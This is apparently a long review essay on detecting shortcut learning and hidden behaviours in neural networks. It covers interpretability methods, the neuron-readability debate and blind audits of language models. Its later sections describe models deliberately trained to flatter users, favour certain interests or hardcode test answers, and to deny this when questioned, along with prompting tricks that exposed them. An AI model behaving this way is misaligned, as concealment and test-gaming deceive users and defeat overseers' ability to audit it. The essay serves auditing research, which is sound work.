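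Heat maps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.72–0.83 on one collection of simple computer-drawn shapes and 0.99–1.00 on another. On the second collection, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes. People could see nothing unusual in those maps. This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's heat maps, and it counts against treating the earlier cause-for-concern results as proof that there is nothing to find.

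But the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same shortcut, so the test did not involve an unknown one. A real auditor has no such collection of models. The result would be much more useful if a classifier trained on models that rely on squares and stripes could also detect models that rely on noise.

### Comparing the heat maps of three models

Some shortcuts rely on cues that people can't see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't say how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding where in the image such a cue lies. It needs three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict the patient's sex, and a reference model trained for the original task on data balanced by sex.

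OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by how strongly each model's heat maps highlight them across the whole test set. Call the three rankings a (audited), s (sex) and r (reference). It then removes whatever the reference model can explain:

ρ = correlation between (a − â) and (s − ŝ)

where â and ŝ are the best straight-line predictions of a and s from r. A high ρ means that the audited model pays extra attention to the same regions as the sex predictor.

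In one experiment, the audited model detected fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. When only 50 of its 10,000 training images broke the link between sex and diagnosis, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92. As that number rose to 4,000, ρ fell towards zero. A probe for the patient's sex was much less informative. With one type of network, its AUC was 0.924 for the most biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one, because both models carried information about sex whether or not they used it for the diagnosis.

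OSCAR thus detects reliance on a shortcut better than a probe does, but someone must first suspect that the model uses sex and label every image by sex. With those labels, an auditor could instead measure accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease, and the team's worst-group results do reveal the problem. Unlike those measurements, OSCAR also shows where the cue is, though people cannot see it.

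Averaging over all images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compare the three models image by image and use software to group images with similar patterns. On five datasets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, they found several patterns within the same dataset, and some groups contained many more of the model's errors than others. An auditor could inspect those groups first. However, the method starts from "known sensitive attributes", so it can divide a suspected shortcut into several forms but cannot discover a new one.

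### Putting names to important sounds

A recent method for audio comes closer to finding an unknown shortcut. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they built one training set in which it always came with a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and one in which the second sound was absent.

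The method works without a list of possible shortcuts. It silences short pieces of a clip to find which ones matter to the classifier, then keeps roughly the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what they hear in these fragments, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models agree on it.

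Four of the five classifiers trained on paired sounds had learned the shortcut, since they were significantly worse at recognising their target without the accompanying sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
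| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None, correctly |

The method identified three shortcuts clearly but described the wind only vaguely. One of the six audio models identified the wind, but the agreement rule discarded that result. There were no false alarms by the team's definition, because the method never reported an accompanying sound for a classifier that had not learned to use it.

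For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list would still have given an auditor some unexpected concepts to investigate, including "Explosion" and "Beep". The team attributes "Explosion" to the audio models misidentifying applause, and "Beep" to music that the method had cut into fragments. It suggests that such concepts can reveal real shortcuts in the data. This is possible, but nobody tested whether this classifier relied on them.

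The fragments seem to have come from clips that contained the accompanying sound. This is reasonable because an auditor's held-out clips would normally contain it too. All five sounds were easy to describe in a word or two. A classifier that relied on the faint hiss of one brand of microphone would be a harder case, as the background blur was for heat maps.

### A replication with very few exceptions

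SpRAy, the software that sorted the horse and aeroplane heat maps, doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts either. Delzer and Bender tested it in 2026 on five image datasets under difficult conditions. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for developing the model, and the smallest groups, in which the false correlation didn't hold, had only ten images each.

SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a small square. It did much worse when smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one. Using its results, the researchers labeled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. When blond hair was correlated with gender, they could not obtain usable groups. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so after trying many settings, they drew the groups by hand on plots of the results.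 They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same groups.

In some of the failures, SpRAy found correlations that the researchers had not planned and that nobody had set up the software or instructed its users to look for. In a set of tissue images, it grouped together those partly covered by a black bar, which happened to appear only with healthy tissue. In the hair-colour data, it grouped faces by background colour. The researchers did not test how far the classifiers relied on either correlation, so both are promising leads but not yet confirmed shortcuts.

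The study also compared ways to repair a model. Several require labels showing which images contain the shortcut feature, and most of these gave worse results with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't require these labels. An image generator alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. In one version of the watermark task, this raised average accuracy across the four groups from 59.4% to 86.6%. In one version of the tissue task, it brought no improvement, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

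This teacher needs to know only the right answer, which a doctor can often provide without suspecting any particular shortcut. In the experiments, though, the teacher was another network trained on data balanced for the shortcut, and building such a dataset requires knowing the shortcut.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing test would keep the shortcut secret from everyone looking for it. One team would train classifiers on realistic medical images, planting a different shortcut in each of some classifiers and none in the rest. Some shortcuts would be visible, like a tag, and others hidden, like scanner grain. Some classifiers would rely only partly on their shortcut. A separate group of auditors would receive each classifier with its ordinary held-out images. They would have a fixed amount of time and could run any paired-input tests they liked, and they would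 have to name the shortcut or report that they had found none.

The auditors would work under one of three randomly assigned conditions: with the classifier's own heat maps, with no heat maps, or with heat maps secretly taken from a normal model. The condition without heat maps is needed because a person may notice a tag just by looking through the images. The substituted maps would show whether any benefit comes from information about the classifier or from drawing attention to conspicuous objects. If auditors found 30% of the shortcuts without heat maps and 60% with the real ones, about 40 audits of flawed classifiers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

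## Are the parts of a large network readable?

Researchers can read a network's internal parts only if those parts have functions they can describe. For years most of them thought single neurons were too tangled to read, so they trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as lists of features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, disputes that assumption. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, helped gather the original evidence and now thinks he misread it.

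### The cat-and-car neuron

Polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other explanations, so a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, found in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied heavily, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition explains this, the pairing is arbitrary, and an auditor who knows the neuron responds to cats cannot guess what else it responds to. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's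 reporting. Researchers could test this by checking whether the neuron also responds to V shapes on other objects, and whether it responds less to a cat or a car when the V is covered.

The other main piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in neurons with spare capacity, for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published example.

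Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed to make sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

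Other studies suggest that individual neurons give an incomplete account of a network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in the same network that were not apparent from its individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that old designs have the flaws he describes, but an auditor has to examine whatever network the developer built.

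### Nine neuron poles in ten

Earlier attempts to interpret neurons in language models had little success. In 2023 Anthropic rated the interpretability of a small model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's new figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's positive and negative activations may do different things, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a model with a million poles, that 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000.

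The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the rater ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The software that classified the neurons also listed "unrelated jobs" for this one, but most were cases where the word "boat" was about to appear. Cammarata advises against treating the number as precise. In smaller samples, where he counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

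He attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A shortcut could look like one of these offshoots. Suppose an X-ray classifier has a neuron for cloudy lungs, and most of the X-rays of cloudy lungs in its training data also showed a metal tag. The neuron might learn to detect the tag too. A rater could reasonably record one main function with a small related offshoot, and the network would count as clean even though the offshoot is what the auditor needs to find.

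### Goodfire's measurements

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to only a few of them.

The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every step. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%. Each prediction therefore seems to depend mainly on a small share of strongly active neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

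An outside group, inneratom-ai, then repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token. At one second per neuron, looking through the larger set would take more than three days for a single token. The group also points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert that is always on. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

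Tigges and colleagues next grouped the situations in which each neuron matters by the neuron's role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A vague description can easily pass this test. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description says "American states". If half the test passages activate the neuron and 4% of the random ones mention some other state, a model using the wrong description would still get 98% of the answers right. Adding passages about Utah and Wyoming to the test would expose the mistake.

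Two other results are harder to get with a vague description. Replacing a switched-off neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

### What a neuron adds to the output

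Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely, both in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, which seem unrelated, but it has a single effect on the output. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

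To see what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, a readout that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages the effects of small changes in a layer's activations on the later output over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate activations into words the model is inclined to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average.

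Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also tested the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to be readable. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

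An auditor looking for shortcuts learns less from a neuron's effect than from what activates it. In the X-ray classifier, one neuron might raise the pneumonia score when it detects a cloudy lung, and another when it detects a tag. Both have the same clear effect, so the auditor can tell them apart only by finding out what activates them.

### The critics' objections

The essay drew both excitement and scepticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings,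 and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible because they measure different things. An auditor could have a correct label for every neuron and still not know how 286,000 of them combine to produce one word. Cammarata says that his findings are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

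Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explaining a model on familiar text is much less useful than predicting its behaviour in new situations, and asks what texts Goodfire used. The post suggests harder ones, including gibberish, puzzles whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt, odd strings known to make models misbehave, and prompts written to get around safeguards. A neuron may have one obvious function in encyclopedia articles and another in texts like these. Auditors most need reliable labels for unusual inputs, because shortcuts tend to fail on them, but labels that hold only for ordinary text would be least reliable there.

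Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer too. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want independent replications, though Arora's team and the two Anthropic researchers, who work outside Goodfire, also find neurons more useful than researchers used to think.

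### What an average can hide

Suppose these researchers are right that most neurons are readable. A shortcut could still escape measures that average over all inputs. Imagine a part of a network that matters on one input in a thousand, where removing it adds 1.0 to the loss. The average loss then rises by

(1/1,000) × 1.0 = 0.001

An extra loss of 1.0 is a large change on the affected inputs. It divides the probability of the right answer by about 2.7, so a model that was 74% sure would become 27% sure. But if the average loss is 2.0, the 2.9% rise that Goodfire measured is 0.058, which is as much as removing 58 such parts would add if each were needed on a different 0.1% of inputs.

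Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually lowered a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

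This problem affects Goodfire's procedure less than it first seems to, because the procedure chooses which neurons to keep separately for each token. A neuron that responds strongly to a rare metal tag would be kept whenever a tag appeared, but a shortcut made up of weak activations would be lost. In the earlier example of a paired-input test, a tag added 3 points to a classifier's total. If 30 neurons supplied 0.1 points each, the procedure might remove them all, and an auditor who studied only strong activations would never look at them.

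Labels are also unreliable when two features always occur together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the translation masculine. On that data, "detects doctors" and "detects men" describe the neuron equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their profession. Almost any shortcut creates the same ambiguity, and only examples with one feature but not the other, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, can resolve it.

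### Dead salmon and random networks

Readable labels can also be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has this problem and a more fundamental one.

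The paper's example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in the activations that matched whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as expected, since 200 comparisons with no real effect yield about ten such results. The standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them.

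A probe trained on the random network also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. The correction doesn't address this because the information is really there. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomised weights and reporting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a simple test, because if training made no difference, the trained network would score highest of the 21 only about 4.8% of the time.

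Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in comparisons with random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that are partly random. The partly random ones scored about as well as the trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Features that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the network computes with.

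Practical tests have been disappointing too. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders underperformed, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying false correlations, which is what an auditor would most like them to do, but that simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results.

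These results make Cammarata's proposal to study neurons directly more attractive, because it needs no second network that could introduce errors. Neuron descriptions still have to pass the same checks. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions in the model. Having the agents describe neurons in a network with random weights would also help, by showing how many plausible descriptions they produce when there is nothing to find.

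### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even in a trained network, several explanations may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every possible explanation of a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs, so only the network's internals could show which one it uses.

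The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every sub-network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign a logical step, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the steps matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in all, most of them incompatible with each other.

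Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, and real language models learn a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

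An auditor doesn't always need a unique explanation. If 85 circuits all include a path from the metal tag to the diagnosis, it hardly matters which one is right. It does matter if only some include that path, even though all of them fit the images the auditor used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit in such cases instead of picking one. The auditor can then narrow the set with more varied interventions, such as copying activations between inputs as well as switching parts off.

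### Descriptions that pass their test without being true

Natural-language autoencoders turn activations into sentences. They seem to have a built-in test, because a second network has to rebuild each activation from its description. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checked what can be inferred from the test score about individual claims in the descriptions.

Dingeto took a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time in its descriptions. If the reconstruction got worse, it had depended on that claim. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the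 true figure would be around 7%.

The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to reflect the general subject of a text and little of its detail. Anthropic's researchers had likewise warned that broad themes were more reliable than specifics. But a shortcut is often a specific detail, such as a hospital's tag or a user's name.

The two networks can also develop a private code. In artificial data where Dingeto knew the content of every activation, false wording helped the reconstruction in all five standard training runs. It is as if one network always wrote "baker" for a sailor, and the other learned to read "baker" as "sailor". The reconstruction would be excellent, but the description would mislead a person reading it. When Dingeto replaced the second network with one trained separately, the false wording mostly stopped helping,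 while true claims still helped. An auditor could use the same swap to look for codes.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the original model so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read. In a small language model, a probe could then tell the descriptions' true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, and it can't be added to a finished model. The evidence also comes from one released autoencoder and small experiments, most run only once.

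*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The paper applies this to the experiment in which Claude chose odd numbers more often after researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description. The result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief about rewards, the task's instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, since the same edit could have shifted any of these.

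Some researchers prefer tests that change a model's internals and check for a predicted result. In one such test, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal "Texas" feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the model had not been using the "Texas" feature to find the capital, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

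### Predicting what the model will do

Some of the dispute over neurons is about definitions. The two sides could settle that part by agreeing in advance on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough for raters to ignore. The raters shouldn't know whether a neuron comes from a trained network or a random one. The group behind the 23-model comparison is planning a labelling study to test the 90% claim. The study would be more informative if it included the unusual texts critics have asked for and near misses, such as texts about Utah for a Colorado neuron.

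A high score in that study still wouldn't show that readable neurons make shortcuts visible. Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which suggests a more demanding test. Two teams would label the same network separately, using only ordinary data. A third team would then write inputs that separate features which normally occur together, such as X-rays with a tag but no disease. Before anyone ran the network on these inputs, both labelling teams would predict its outputs. A comparison group that had seen only the network's earlier inputs and outputs would do the same. If the labelling teams agreed with each other and predicted clearly better than the comparison group, their labels would contain information about the network that can't be learned from its ordinary behaviour.

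## Do auditors who can look inside find more than those who only test?

An accurate account of a network's parts helps an auditor only if it leads to faults that ordinary tests would miss. Researchers can measure this with a blind audit. One team trains a model to have a particular fault and keeps the fault secret. Other people, or AI agents, then try to work out what is wrong with the model. Because the first team knows the fault, it can mark the auditors' reports. It also controls what each auditor may see, so it can compare how well auditors do with and without access to the model's internals.

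Most blind audits so far have used language models. The implanted fault is usually a hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user, rather than a shortcut in the strict sense. But the auditors' task is much the same, because they have to find out what a model's outputs depend on without knowing where to look.

### Four teams and one model

In 2025, Samuel Marks, who also led the work on the profession classifier, ran a well-known blind audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots using a second network, called a reward model, that scores replies in place of human raters. The team invented 52 reward-model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents that presented these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well,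 so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. The team also trained it never to admit this tendency.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been made. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send it prompts. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that three teams succeeded and that the team without training data failed.

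Four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

The way the other teams succeeded suggests that success depended mainly on the data. Once they found the small set of documents about reward models, they could read the full list of errors or ask the chatbot for it. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until finding one that responded most strongly to those documents.

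Anthropic later found the documents just as easily by using the same sentence to search the training data directly, with a program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The autoencoder, which had seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, was therefore not needed to find them. It did have an advantage when the auditor started from a single odd reply, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette brings up only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote its recipe included some about reward models' errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

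Some techniques that don't need the weights also worked. When auditors started the model's reply with what looked like private notes, it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The model was also more likely to reveal what it had been trained to hide when it had to write the user's messages, presumably because that training had covered only its own replies.

### Repeating the audit without the training data

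Human auditors can attempt such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start fresh each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original audit, audit the same chatbot. They varied whether the agent could use autoencoder features, search the training data, or read a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of activations. They trained both autoencoders on generic text that did not include the documents about reward models.

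Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time when they could read these descriptions and less than 3% of the time when they couldn't, even with other internal tools. In a typical success, the agent got the chatbot to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. This is good evidence that an internal tool can uncover a cause that conversation alone rarely reveals. The network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the implanted knowledge in its own weights.

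The agent still failed in at least 85% of its audits. Ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would still have to recognise which reports were correct. The choice of layer also mattered, and the team knew from earlier work which one to use. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular odd behaviours but not reward models.

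The definition of success was also narrow. The agent had to establish that the chatbot knew about reward models' errors as a documented phenomenon, and the team had adjusted its marking rules to credit evidence of this from internals. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found, so an auditor who only wanted to know whether chocolate appears where it shouldn't would have gained little from them.

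The results also depended on the agents' access to the training data. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The descriptions didn't help these agents. Agents with data from all stages did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and looked mostly there, and the descriptions did help them.

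### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Tests on a single model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code.

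Each behaviour has four versions. In two, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other two, it learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to reveal its hidden behaviour when questioned. The weaker form of this training only gave the model discreet replies to imitate, while the stronger form also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour.

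The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing in all 13 settings, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each model was audited 16 times in each setting, for a total of 11,648 audits.

| Extra tool | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
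| None, only chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, without chat formatting | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts, each with the first words of the model's reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own inputs | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
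| Results from Petri, an automatic safety tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In a blog post from March, Sheshadri and colleagues had given slightly different figures, including about 37% for plain chat. They later found that a mistake in the data for the stronger secrecy training had taught some models to write the user's next message after their own. They retrained those models and repeated the experiments, and generated prompts remained the best tools.

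The five internal tools helped mainly on easier targets. Among models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

The best black-box tool, generated texts, also worked much better on some types of model than on others. It led to success in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits for the two groups of models trained on documents. All four groups are the same size, so the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour will probably produce something similar when asked to continue a text, but a model that learned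 a shortcut by accident has no such documents to imitate. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool in that group, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Some gains were very large, including on one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The blog post reported that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, raised success on this model from 0% to 88%. In the corrected paper, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with the oracle. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because the tool listed features related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs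 with each of two prompt-generating tools, so auditors didn't need internal access to find this behaviour. The model was also one of 12 that the team had used while adjusting its tools, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

Another model praised the work of Anthropic researchers without reservation and treated everyone else normally, much like the chatbot in earlier experiments whose answers changed with the user's identity. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

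### Why useful evidence goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They told a language model what the hidden behaviour was, showed it the tools' output, and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

The agent sometimes hardly used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue a text, it never did. When it could write the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. Tools that generate a hundred varied inputs at once depend less on the agent's initiative, which probably explains much of their success.

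Other tools misled the agent. Models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these reports. Petri mostly tests for dramatic misconduct such as sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the implanted behaviour.

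The agent also had to think of the right hypothesis, which is harder than recognising evidence for a known answer. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the autoencoder listed features related to input and output formats in programming competitions. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

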